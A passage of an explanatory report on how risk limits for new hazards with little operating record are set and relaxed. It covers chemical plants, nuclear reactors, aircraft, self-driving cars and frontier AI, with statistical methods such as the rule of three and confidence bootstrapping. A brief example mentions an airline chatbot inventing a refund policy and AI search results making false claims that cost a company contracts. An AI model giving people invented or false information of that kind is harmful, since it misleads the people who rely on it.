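# Risk limits for hazards with little operating experience, and how they relax as evidence accumulates

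## Why a hazard without a record might face stricter limits

Governments and companies that run dangerous technologies usually decide how much risk they will accept, then look for evidence that a technology stays within that limit. For an old technology, most of the evidence comes from its accident record. A new technology has no such record, so engineers estimate its risk from its design, tests of its parts and expert judgment. Their estimate may be far too low. Regulators, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether that possibility justifies a stricter limit at the start, and about what evidence should be required to relax it later.

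In a hypothetical example, four thousand chemical plants of an old kind have each run for fifty years, and twenty of them have had a catastrophic gas release, a rate of one per 10,000 years of plant operation. A new kind of plant has not been built yet, but its designers have worked through the ways it could fail, and their best estimate is the same rate. A release would do the same damage at either kind of plant. Should both kinds face the same limit?

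Operating experience is the recorded use of a system, including its failures. For the old plant, it is fifty years of logs. Exposure is the amount of use during which the hazard could have caused harm, here 200,000 plant-years. Dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate. This is only an estimate of the true rate, because the same plants could easily have had fifteen or twenty-six accidents by chance instead of twenty. Analysts therefore report an uncertainty band, the range within which they believe the true rate lies, with a stated confidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its glossary entry *Uncertainty range* that the band often runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For the old plant, this band runs from about one release in 15,000 years to one in 7,000. The designers of the new plant might honestly give a band from one release in a million years to one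 in a hundred.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that a regulator, company or society says it will accept. Writers on AI often call it a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a possible threshold, under which an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

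### Chance and ignorance

Even someone who knew the old plant's exact failure rate could not predict the year of its next release. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) calls this aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness in events, and distinguishes it from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the system. One example of aleatory uncertainty, from NRC lecture slides, is the number of times a safety relief valve operates before it fails. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and this reduction lets a regulator set a strict provisional limit, intending to revise it as evidence arrives.

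The NRC glossary further divides ignorance into three kinds. The designers of the new plant may not know the failure rate of a particular pump (parameter uncertainty). They may not understand how a crack grows in the plant's steel under conditions that nobody has tested (model uncertainty). Or their list of accident sequences may be missing one (completeness uncertainty), which the glossary treats as impossible to quantify. The new plant's uncertainty band can include doubt about the pump but not about a sequence that nobody has thought of, so the band may still be too narrow even though it is wide. Most of the old plant's overlooked sequences have had a chance to happen in its fifty years of operation, though one that occurs less than once in 200,000 plant-years may not have happened yet.

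### Two meanings of "fat-tailed"

A probability distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more likely than they would be under a normal curve. In discussions of risk, "fat tail" can describe either of two quantities, and the remedies differ.

There can be uncertainty about how often harm occurs even when every release would be the same size. Suppose the designers of a new plant are 99 percent sure that their analysis is right. If it is right, the true rate is one release in a million years, and if it is wrong, the rate is one in a hundred years. Averaging over both possibilities gives the designers' best estimate, which is almost exactly one release in 10,000 years. About 99 percent of that figure comes from the 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong.

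The severity of accidents can have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare accidents cause much of the total harm. If 999 accidents cost $100,000 each and the thousandth costs $1 billion, the last accounts for about nine-tenths of the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, warns that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the worst single losses appear to be growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a Minnesota solar company's lawsuit against Google over false claims in AI search results and tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. If the tail becomes heavy enough, insurers can no longer protect themselves by selling more policies, because each one adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover.

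A hazard can have a fat tail in frequency or in severity without having both. Seismologists know fairly well how often earthquakes strike a region, but the damage is still fat-tailed. A new kitchen appliance might have a wholly unknown failure rate but be incapable of killing more than one household. Operating experience is more informative about frequency than about severity. A few hundred plant-years without a release would make a rate of one release per hundred plant-years hard to believe. A long run of small accidents is little guide to the size of the largest one, so a regulator worried about severity may do better to cap the quantity of gas on the site.

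### Three things a regulator can make stricter

The most direct way to be strict with the new plant is to lower the risk tolerance. The regulator accepts one release in 10,000 years from the old plant but only one in 100,000 years from the new one, so the new plant must be ten times as safe.

Alternatively, the regulator can keep the tolerance at one in 10,000 and raise the burden of proof, which is the amount and kind of evidence needed to show that the plant meets it. A best estimate below the limit might be enough for the old plant, while the operator of the new one might have to show that even the upper end of the uncertainty band is below it. Someone also has to bear this burden, and *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) contrasts two American ways of assigning it. In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, had to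 demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten a standard for an existing chemical. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses new food additives, can refuse one simply because the applicant has not proved it safe.

An operating restriction limits how, where or how much a system may be used. A regulator might allow three new plants instead of three hundred, limit them to a quarter of capacity and keep them away from towns. Fewer people would then be exposed to harm if the designers are wrong, and the regulator can leave the tolerance and the standard of evidence unchanged.

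Much of the disagreement about new hazards comes from confusing these three. A lawyer who says that old and new plants should meet the same standard may mean the same tolerance, while an engineer who answers that the new plant needs more testing is talking about the burden of proof. The two can agree completely. Legal principles sometimes combine several kinds of strictness. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) describes a strong form of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on those who create potential risks and requires regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He rejects it because every course, including inaction, creates some risk, so the principle forbids all of them. This objection seems decisive against a rule that bans whatever is unproven. It is weaker against letting three plants run under observation, although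 delaying further plants would also harm people if the new plant is the safer one.

### The consistency objection

If the two plants have the same expected harm (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do), then a death at one matters as much as a death at the other, and a regulator who spends more to prevent a death at the new plant could save more lives by shifting some of that spending to the other. Extra strictness can also cause harm, because new products mostly replace old ones, which may be more dangerous. Huber complained that the FDA could not lawfully approve the sweetener aspartame because it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale; aspartame had to pass an absolute test, and approval took ten years. When the FDA banned bottles made of one plastic because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, it had no power to consider the danger of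 glass bottles, which before plastic had exploded and injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. In the largest case, the US Clean Air Act put stricter rules on new coal plants than on existing ones, which made it cheaper to keep an old plant running than to build a cleaner one. Engineers had expected a coal plant to last about thirty years. By 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, more than three-quarters of American coal capacity was older than that, and nearly a fifth was over fifty.

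New hazards do not always face stricter limits, however. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argued that American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles because the agencies bore the burden of proof. An agency that has to justify a rule with evidence waits for the evidence, and by the time it has enough, the industry has consolidated and gained the political influence to resist. Huber's examples come mostly from fields where a law already required a licence before sale. Where no such law exists, a new hazard can avoid regulation because it has no record.

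The usual reply to the consistency objection is that the two estimates do not deserve equal trust. Huber anticipated a cruder version, that risks are unmeasurable, and called it rubbish, since nobody can rationally control what they cannot measure. But the reply needs only the weaker claim that engineers have measured one risk much better than the other. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), put this into a short formula. Call the failure probability that the safety analysis supports *q*L, the confidence that the analysis is right *p*L, and the worst plausible failure probability if it is wrong *q*H. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

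*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H

One analysis of a new aircraft type assumes a claimed probability of catastrophe of one in a billion per flight, 99 percent confidence in that claim, and a probability of one in a thousand if the claim is false. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would change almost nothing, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the claim is false. The analysis cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where careful safety assessments proved badly wrong. It also notes that industries already act on this doubt by putting new critical systems into service in small numbers and watching them, which is an operating restriction and does not require a lower risk tolerance.

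How far this answers the objection depends on what "best estimate" means. If the new plant's figure assumes that the analysis is correct, the two plants never had equal expected harm, and the objection fails. If the designers have already averaged in the chance that they are wrong, as in the example of 99 percent confidence, the expected harm next year really is equal. A stricter limit then needs another argument, for instance about the harm a mistake would do once hundreds of plants had copied it. Huber's warning that people easily overestimate a risk when there are no bodies to count also still applies. Whether early estimates have more often been too low or too high is a historical question.

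### Why the question arises for AI

The gravest harms that people fear from AI, such as a biological attack planned with its help or the loss of human control over an advanced system, have no accident record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the lack of historical data among the obstacles to estimating such risks. Methods from older industries transfer poorly. The standard nuclear technique breaks a catastrophe into component failures and assigns a probability to each, which works when engineers can name the failures in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings do not meet that condition. *Dark Speculation* (2025) compares AI with medicine, where a doctor can identify liver damage from a drug with a laboratory test, record it and add it to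 other cases. For AI, there may be relevant events that no one has thought of, which is the NRC's completeness uncertainty on a much larger scale.

As a result, AI developers seldom state a risk tolerance. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which name abilities that a model must not have without added safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this practice by arguing that risk itself is currently difficult to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance and treats its capability thresholds as implicit tolerances. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the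 margin has to allow for tests that miss a model's full abilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that users get around. This margin raises the burden of proof, but developers still need a tolerance to measure it from.

The other difficulty is that AI developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months, while a chemical plant built in 1976 may still be running and adding to its record. This report calls the pattern capability turnover. A new model can have abilities that its predecessor's users never had the chance to misuse. A popular model may go through billions of conversations before its developer retires it, which is a lot of exposure to everyday errors. It is much less clear how much of that experience counts as evidence about the next model.

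## What a clean record can prove, and how much further operation it justifies

A clean record is a period of operating experience in which the harm in question did not occur. Dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low, because a dangerous system can run for a while without an accident. A more useful figure is the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced such a record. This rate is easiest to calculate for a system that never changes and always faces the same conditions.

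### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability *p* of failing at every trial and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a hundred, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99^300, or just under 5 percent. Anyone who sees 300 clean trials can reasonably conclude that the rate is below one in a hundred, since a system that bad would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. For any *n*, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the clean run would have had a chance of exactly 5 percent:

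(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95 percent and the shortcut gives 3 percent. The constant rises to 4.6 for 99 percent confidence and falls to 0.7 for 50 percent, a level the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components.

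A regulator would need 30,000 plant-years without a release to confirm a rate of one release in 10,000 years at the new chemical plant. Three plants would take 10,000 years to accumulate that record.

The best-known application is to self-driving cars. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Even in the best case, with no deaths, a developer would need 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars are about as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would be expected. The same fleet would need 400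 years to drive that far. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the first test would take only a few million injury-free miles if it were applied to injuries.

*Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (CleanTechnica, December 2025) put the dataset of the driverless taxi company Waymo at 96 million miles. Cars with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have about a 35 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

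As Kalra and Paddock explain in a note, "95 percent confidence" describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, not a 95 percent probability that the cars are safe enough. To get a probability for one particular car, an analyst also has to estimate how likely it was to be safe before it had driven a mile.

### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation sets a much harder target. For some critical systems, regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defended this target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours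 without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

Littlewood and Strigini came to much the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about the system and updates by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is

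*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the observer gives even odds that the system will last another 1,000, and a 90% chance that it will last another 111. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion clean hours. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system needs fewer, but then the confidence comes almost entirely from that belief. In one example, the developer can run only 1,000 hours of tests and wants even odds that the system will last a million hours. The observer essentially has to believe it will last that long before the tests begin.

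Littlewood and Strigini considered what evidence other than operation could justify such a belief, and found each kind too weak. If a company's methods have succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, the expected chance that they succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which after ten successes is still only 92 percent. Several teams can write the same program separately, so that one version may work when another fails, but experiments had shown that different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required.

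For design faults, Western aviation regulators check that the developer followed demanding practices rather than asking for a statistical demonstration, according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Britain's nuclear regulator does ask for statistical tests, but usually for systems with more modest targets.

One of those targets was originally stricter. In the early 1990s, the computer-based protection system for the Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, or occasions on which it has to act. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. Engineers then reviewed the safety of the whole plant and found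 that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later tests supported the weaker figure with high confidence. The backup system had helped reduce the evidence needed for the software, since it takes 4,602 clean demands to be 99 percent confident of one failure in 1,000 and about ten times as many for one in 10,000.

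### Starting only from beliefs one can defend

If operation alone cannot supply enough evidence, an assessor has to combine it with prior judgments, which may be wrong. In the aircraft example from the 2024 analysis by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, the claimed rate is one in a billion, and the assumed worst case if that claim is false is one in a thousand. Before the aircraft has flown, a 1 percent doubt about the claim is enough to raise the expected risk to about one in 100,000. Each clean flight then makes it a little less likely that the claim is false. It also makes the worst case less plausible, since an aircraft that bad would probably have crashed within a few thousand flights. An assessor who updates the confidence in the claim therefore has to revise the worst case as well.

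Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had solved this problem with a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian analysis normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before any evidence comes in. Hardly any expert can honestly provide one, so analysts often use a curve that is convenient to calculate with. In the conservative method, experts state only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80 percent sure that the failure probability is no higher than one in 100,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the analyst uses the one that gives the worst answer after accounting for the observed record.

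With a single stated belief and a clean record, the worst prior puts the whole 80 percent at one in 100,000, the least favourable value the expert's statement allows. It puts the other 20 percent at a failure probability of roughly 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean demands. A system with that failure probability still has about a 37 percent chance of showing a clean record. Moving the 20 percent to a much lower value would add little risk, and a system with a much higher failure probability would almost certainly have failed already.

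As clean demands accumulate, this second value shrinks and the estimate falls with it. In the example with 80 percent confidence, the assessor needs about 1,000 clean demands to justify an expected failure probability of one in 10,000, which is still ten times worse than the original claim. After 10,000 clean demands, the figure falls to about 1.8 in 100,000. The aircraft with the one-in-a-billion claim would need around 3.7 million clean flights to bring its expected risk down to twice the claimed rate. A hundred aircraft, each making four flights a day, would take about 25 years to fly that many.

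The early improvement can be much faster when the claim is modest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues considered an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system's failure probability is no higher than one in 2,000. Before any operation, the worst-case estimate is about one in 95, because the remaining 1 percent of doubt allows for a system that always fails. After only 50 demands without a failure, the estimate drops to about one in 1,750. Even an unlimited clean record can't bring it below one in 2,000, because the expert has said nothing about lower probabilities. But if the expert also gives some probability, even a small one, to the system having no faults at all, the estimate can fall towards zero. Such a belief can be reasonable for a simple device if engineers have checked its logic completely.

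The choice of prior can change the required record by a large factor. Suppose an assessor who knows nothing about a system treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 4,602 clean demands, this prior gives a probability of about 99 percent that the system will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, then took the worst prior consistent with those totals. The assessor now needed between 39,000 and 47,000 clean demands to reach the same conclusion, depending on where the ranges began and ended. The original calculation required only about a tenth as many because it relied on how the prior spread probability within each range, which nobody had justified.

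A strong belief has the opposite effect. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applied the conservative method to self-driving cars. If an assessor is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles, the method requires only 69 million clean miles instead of the classical calculation's 275 million, but that is a lot of confidence to have in a car before it has driven on the road.

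A prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the highest risk for the next demand may not give the highest risk for the next thousand. An assessor who wants a cautious estimate for a thousand demands has to search again for the worst prior, rather than multiply the single-demand estimate by a thousand.

### Confidence bootstrapping

A regulator can usually approve a fleet in stages, allowing a few vehicles to operate for a few months and then using their record to decide what to allow next. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. Modest initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, a clean record from that operation raises the confidence, and the higher confidence justifies more. In their 2022 paper, they calculate how large each step can be.

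The assessor first states a confidence, say 0.9, that the system has no dangerous design fault. If there is such a fault, the assessor assumes nothing about how often it would cause a mishap, and the analyst again assumes the worst case. If the system then completes some amount of operation without a mishap, the chance that it will complete a further five times that amount without one is at least 94 percent.

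In a hypothetical group of a hundred such systems, ninety have no dangerous fault. In the worst case, the fault in the other ten has a 69 percent chance of causing no mishap in the first period, so about seven of the ten still have clean records. About six of those seven have a mishap in the next period, which is five times as long. That is six of the 97 systems with clean records, or about 6 percent. This is the worst case because a fault that caused mishaps more often would be more likely to have caused one already, while one that caused them less often would be less likely to cause one in the next period.

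Most of that 94 percent comes from the prior. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the system has no fault already has, before seeing it operate, at least 90 percent confidence that it will never have a mishap. The clean record adds four points over the longer period, or about seven over a period equal to the record itself. A clean record can support a short extension even with much less prior confidence. An assessor who thinks a dangerous fault is as likely as not can still reach 95 percent confidence of no mishap over a further period one-fifth as long as the record.

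### When the fleet grows

These multiples refer to amounts of operation, such as vehicle-months, and a growing fleet uses them up faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. The number on the road rises in proportion to time, so their total operation rises with the square of time. If the past record supports *k* times as much future operation, the total may grow to *k* + 1 times its present size. The time since production began may then grow by a factor of √(*k* + 1), and the time remaining is

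√(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time already past

With *k* = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year without a mishap has five more years before its confidence horizon, the point at which the risk reaches the accepted limit. If the fleet instead grows through production at a constant rate, it has about a year and five months, whatever that rate is.

The table gives some of the values Bishop and colleagues calculated. The last three columns show how sure the assessor must be at the start that there is no dangerous fault if the chance of no mishap is to reach the chosen level.

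| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | Future time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time | Prior needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 86% | 93% | 99% |

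A sudden expansion can shorten the horizon sharply. In one example, a company runs five autonomous vehicles for two years in a restricted site such as a mine. With *k* = 5, their clean record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the record covers only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months. A regulator could use a calculation like this to set the pace of expansion, as an operating restriction that relaxes by a known rule.

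The 2022 paper also works through the example of a test fleet on public roads. After simulations, test-track runs and laboratory work, a decision maker is 80 percent confident that the cars will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. The decision maker wants a 90 percent chance of no accident during the tests, which by the table gives *k* = 3. One car drives for the first month without an accident, which justifies running three cars in the second month. After another clean month, the fleet has four vehicle-months of experience, which would justify twelve more. The company runs nine cars in the third month and keeps the fleet at that size. After that month, also clean, it has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 vehicle-months without an accident, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 months of driving for nine cars.

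The table assumes some chance that the system never fails, whereas this decision maker believes only that its failure rate is very low. Bishop and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for the first 100 vehicle-months. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, that is a million kilometres, and the low rate adds a risk of only 1 percent over that distance. The approximation is no longer accurate for longer operation, and the decision maker needs additional evidence from simulation and other checks.

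The calculation multiplies past operation by three, so it cannot justify the first month, when there is no past operation. The decision maker has only the 80 percent confidence from simulations and test tracks. In the method's worst case, the first car could have a 20 percent chance of an accident.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, argued in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that bootstrapping on public roads, which uses a period without mishaps to justify further testing, exposes other road users to undue risk. He made the same criticism of "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a belief that the system may have no fault, and of the gradual release of software updates. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concluded that "safety testing" with no driver in the car is unsafe and that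 bootstrapping will not fix this.

A self-driving car with ten times the death rate of human drivers would still have about a 90 percent chance of completing its first million miles without a death. A developer who expanded the fleet because of that record would have learned very little about the risk of fatal crashes, and people who never agreed to take part would be sharing the road with more of the cars.

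*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, an article by a robocar commentator, argues instead that developers should learn what they can from simulators, tracks and supervised driving, then put cars on the road on a trial basis and withdraw them if incidents exceed the safety goal. It argues that a car far worse than the goal would come off the road very quickly. This works well for minor crashes, which are frequent, but it is slow for deaths, since the car that is ten times as deadly has an even chance of driving more than six million miles before it first kills someone. Where a single accident would be a catastrophe, it is too late to withdraw the system afterwards.

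Bishop and colleagues attach conditions to their method that answer part of the objection. Neither the system nor the way people use it may change. Past operation must also be a fair sample of future operation, so driving in summer cannot support a claim about winter, and one test car cannot represent all the regions where a fleet will operate. They think these conditions may well hold for a crane in a factory or a truck in a mine. For cars they expect companies to sell to millions of people, they claim only that the method can help in the early stage, between software upgrades. Experience with an earlier version still counts if the developer can show convincingly that the change has not made the car less safe.

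A developer who respects these conditions is much less likely to overestimate what a few clean miles prove. But the conditions don't protect pedestrians who encounter the first car, and the method depends on an initial confidence that needs support from other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) conceded Koopman's point that assuming the system doesn't change is normally wrong. He still thought the calculation worth doing, because a claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly overoptimistic. He added that confidence after a period of safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

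The assumption that trials are independent also seldom holds exactly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how an assessor's worst-case confidence changes when the assessor has some doubt about independence. As the clean record grows, this confidence rises at first, then falls, and with a long enough record it approaches zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the software is good or that conditions have stayed easy, and the worst-case prior gives more weight to the second explanation.

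Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe enough, instead of on miles driven. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), he and Wagner proposed that developers combine rigorous engineering with close monitoring of near misses. A near miss is a precursor, a more frequent and less harmful event on the path to a catastrophe. If near misses are much more common than accidents, developers can find and correct the causes before many accidents happen, and can gain confidence faster than losses occur. This approach also requires a decision, before the pilot stage, that the car is expected to be safe enough for it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what evidence can support that first decision and what developers should count afterwards.

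Some industries already introduce new systems gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) noted in their conference slides that safe early operation in these industries rightly reassures people but plays no part in formal certification. An authority approves the type of system based on the safety analysis, and the cautious rollout happens outside that process.

### When the record is no longer clean

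In the 2022 paper's bootstrapping calculation, a single accident removes all confidence in the system's safety, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault, and the worst prior then allows that fault to be as bad as possible. This is sensible early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and the first comes within 100,000, something is probably very wrong. But a car that exactly meets the target has a 10 percent chance of an accident within its first ten million kilometres, and a 50 percent chance within 70 million. Even a fleet that meets the target will therefore have an accident eventually if it keeps driving, and the calculation will then no longer support any confidence in its safety.

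Engineers usually respond to a failure by finding and repairing the fault. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. A repair can introduce a new fault, and even successful repairs bring diminishing returns, since the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a command and control system under test. At its 40th failure, its total running time was 22 times the average time to failure it had reached by then, and at its 130th failure the ratio was 70.

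For an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, one failure roughly doubles the number of demands required, from 4,602 to 9,229. Under the worst-case priors that Salako and Muhammad studied in 2025, the total rises to between 52,000 and 63,000. Under some priors, no number of later successes is enough. This happens when the assessor's evidence cannot rule out failure rates slightly worse than the claim allows. After a failure, the worst prior implies that the system has one of those rates, and a clean record cannot rule that out.

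The detail in the logs also begins to matter after a failure. The 2026 paper considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. While the record is clean, an assessor needs the same number of successes whether or not the log would distinguish these two kinds of failure. After a single failure, the number needed can differ enormously. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who distinguished the two kinds of failure needed around ten trillion more to recover 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who did not.

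This happens because a good monitor might almost never make one kind of error. An error of that kind would then be strong evidence that the monitor is not good, but a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which kind occurred. If the assessor cannot set a minimum rate above zero for each kind of error in a good monitor, no finite number of successes restores the lost confidence. When the log doesn't identify the errors, Salako and Muhammad recommend considering every combination that could have produced it and using the lowest resulting confidence.

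## How early risk estimates compared with the accidents that followed

Before a system has run, assessors have to rely on estimates of its risk. If such estimates have usually been too low, regulators have a reason to correct for that. Nuclear power is the best test of whether they have been, because engineers published numerical estimates early and reactors have since run for more than 15,000 reactor-years. Aviation and spaceflight provide a few well-investigated failures, which are better evidence of how estimates go wrong than of how often they do.

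### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. General Electric had tried in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors by combining the probabilities of the small malfunctions that might lead to one. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the company gave up within eight months, partly because its statisticians did not know reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. In 1966 General Electric produced a figure of one in a million per year by assuming that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, that all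 three had to fail together, and that their probabilities could be multiplied, which is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

The first full calculation was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to pump failures, valve failures and human errors whose rates could be estimated. Adding up the accident sequences gave an estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The team judged that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, which would put the core melt rate between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000 reactor-years.

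The team was also reassured by reactors' operating records. Similar commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which the team called significant, although by the rule of three this record cannot exclude a melt every 67 reactor-years. Including military reactors, the team counted almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, and inferred a rate below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The calculated figure was only twenty times lower, which the team thought reasonable because reactors had not yet had even small accidents.

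After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group of outside experts to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. The data were thin and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The study team had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems meant to back each other up. Other flaws raised the estimate. The team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, and it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

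The NRC accepted these findings. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission kept using the method to compare designs and accident sequences, but told its staff that it is hard to be highly confident in any estimate far below the rate that experience can confirm.

Some in the industry thought that the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. Lellouche's *Further Information on "WASH-1400"* reported that a similar limit on the understatement, derived from operating experience, held at 75 percent confidence but not at 95 percent.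 Science Applications agreed with the critics that the study's error bars were too small, and put the error at a factor of 13.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The 1975 study had been a good guide to what kind of accident to expect, since it ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these contributors enough attention.

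### Counting the meltdowns

In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) compared calculated risks with the worldwide record through 2012. He counted eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. (His list misdates Three Mile Island to 1977.) The companies hoping to sell reactors to India claimed far lower rates for their designs: about 7 in 10 million for Areva's EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for the Russian VVER.

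To see how badly these figures fit, Raju started from the assumption that every accident rate was equally likely and updated it on the record. If *n* accidents have occurred in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a very small claimed rate *λ* is approximately

(*λT*)^(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1)!
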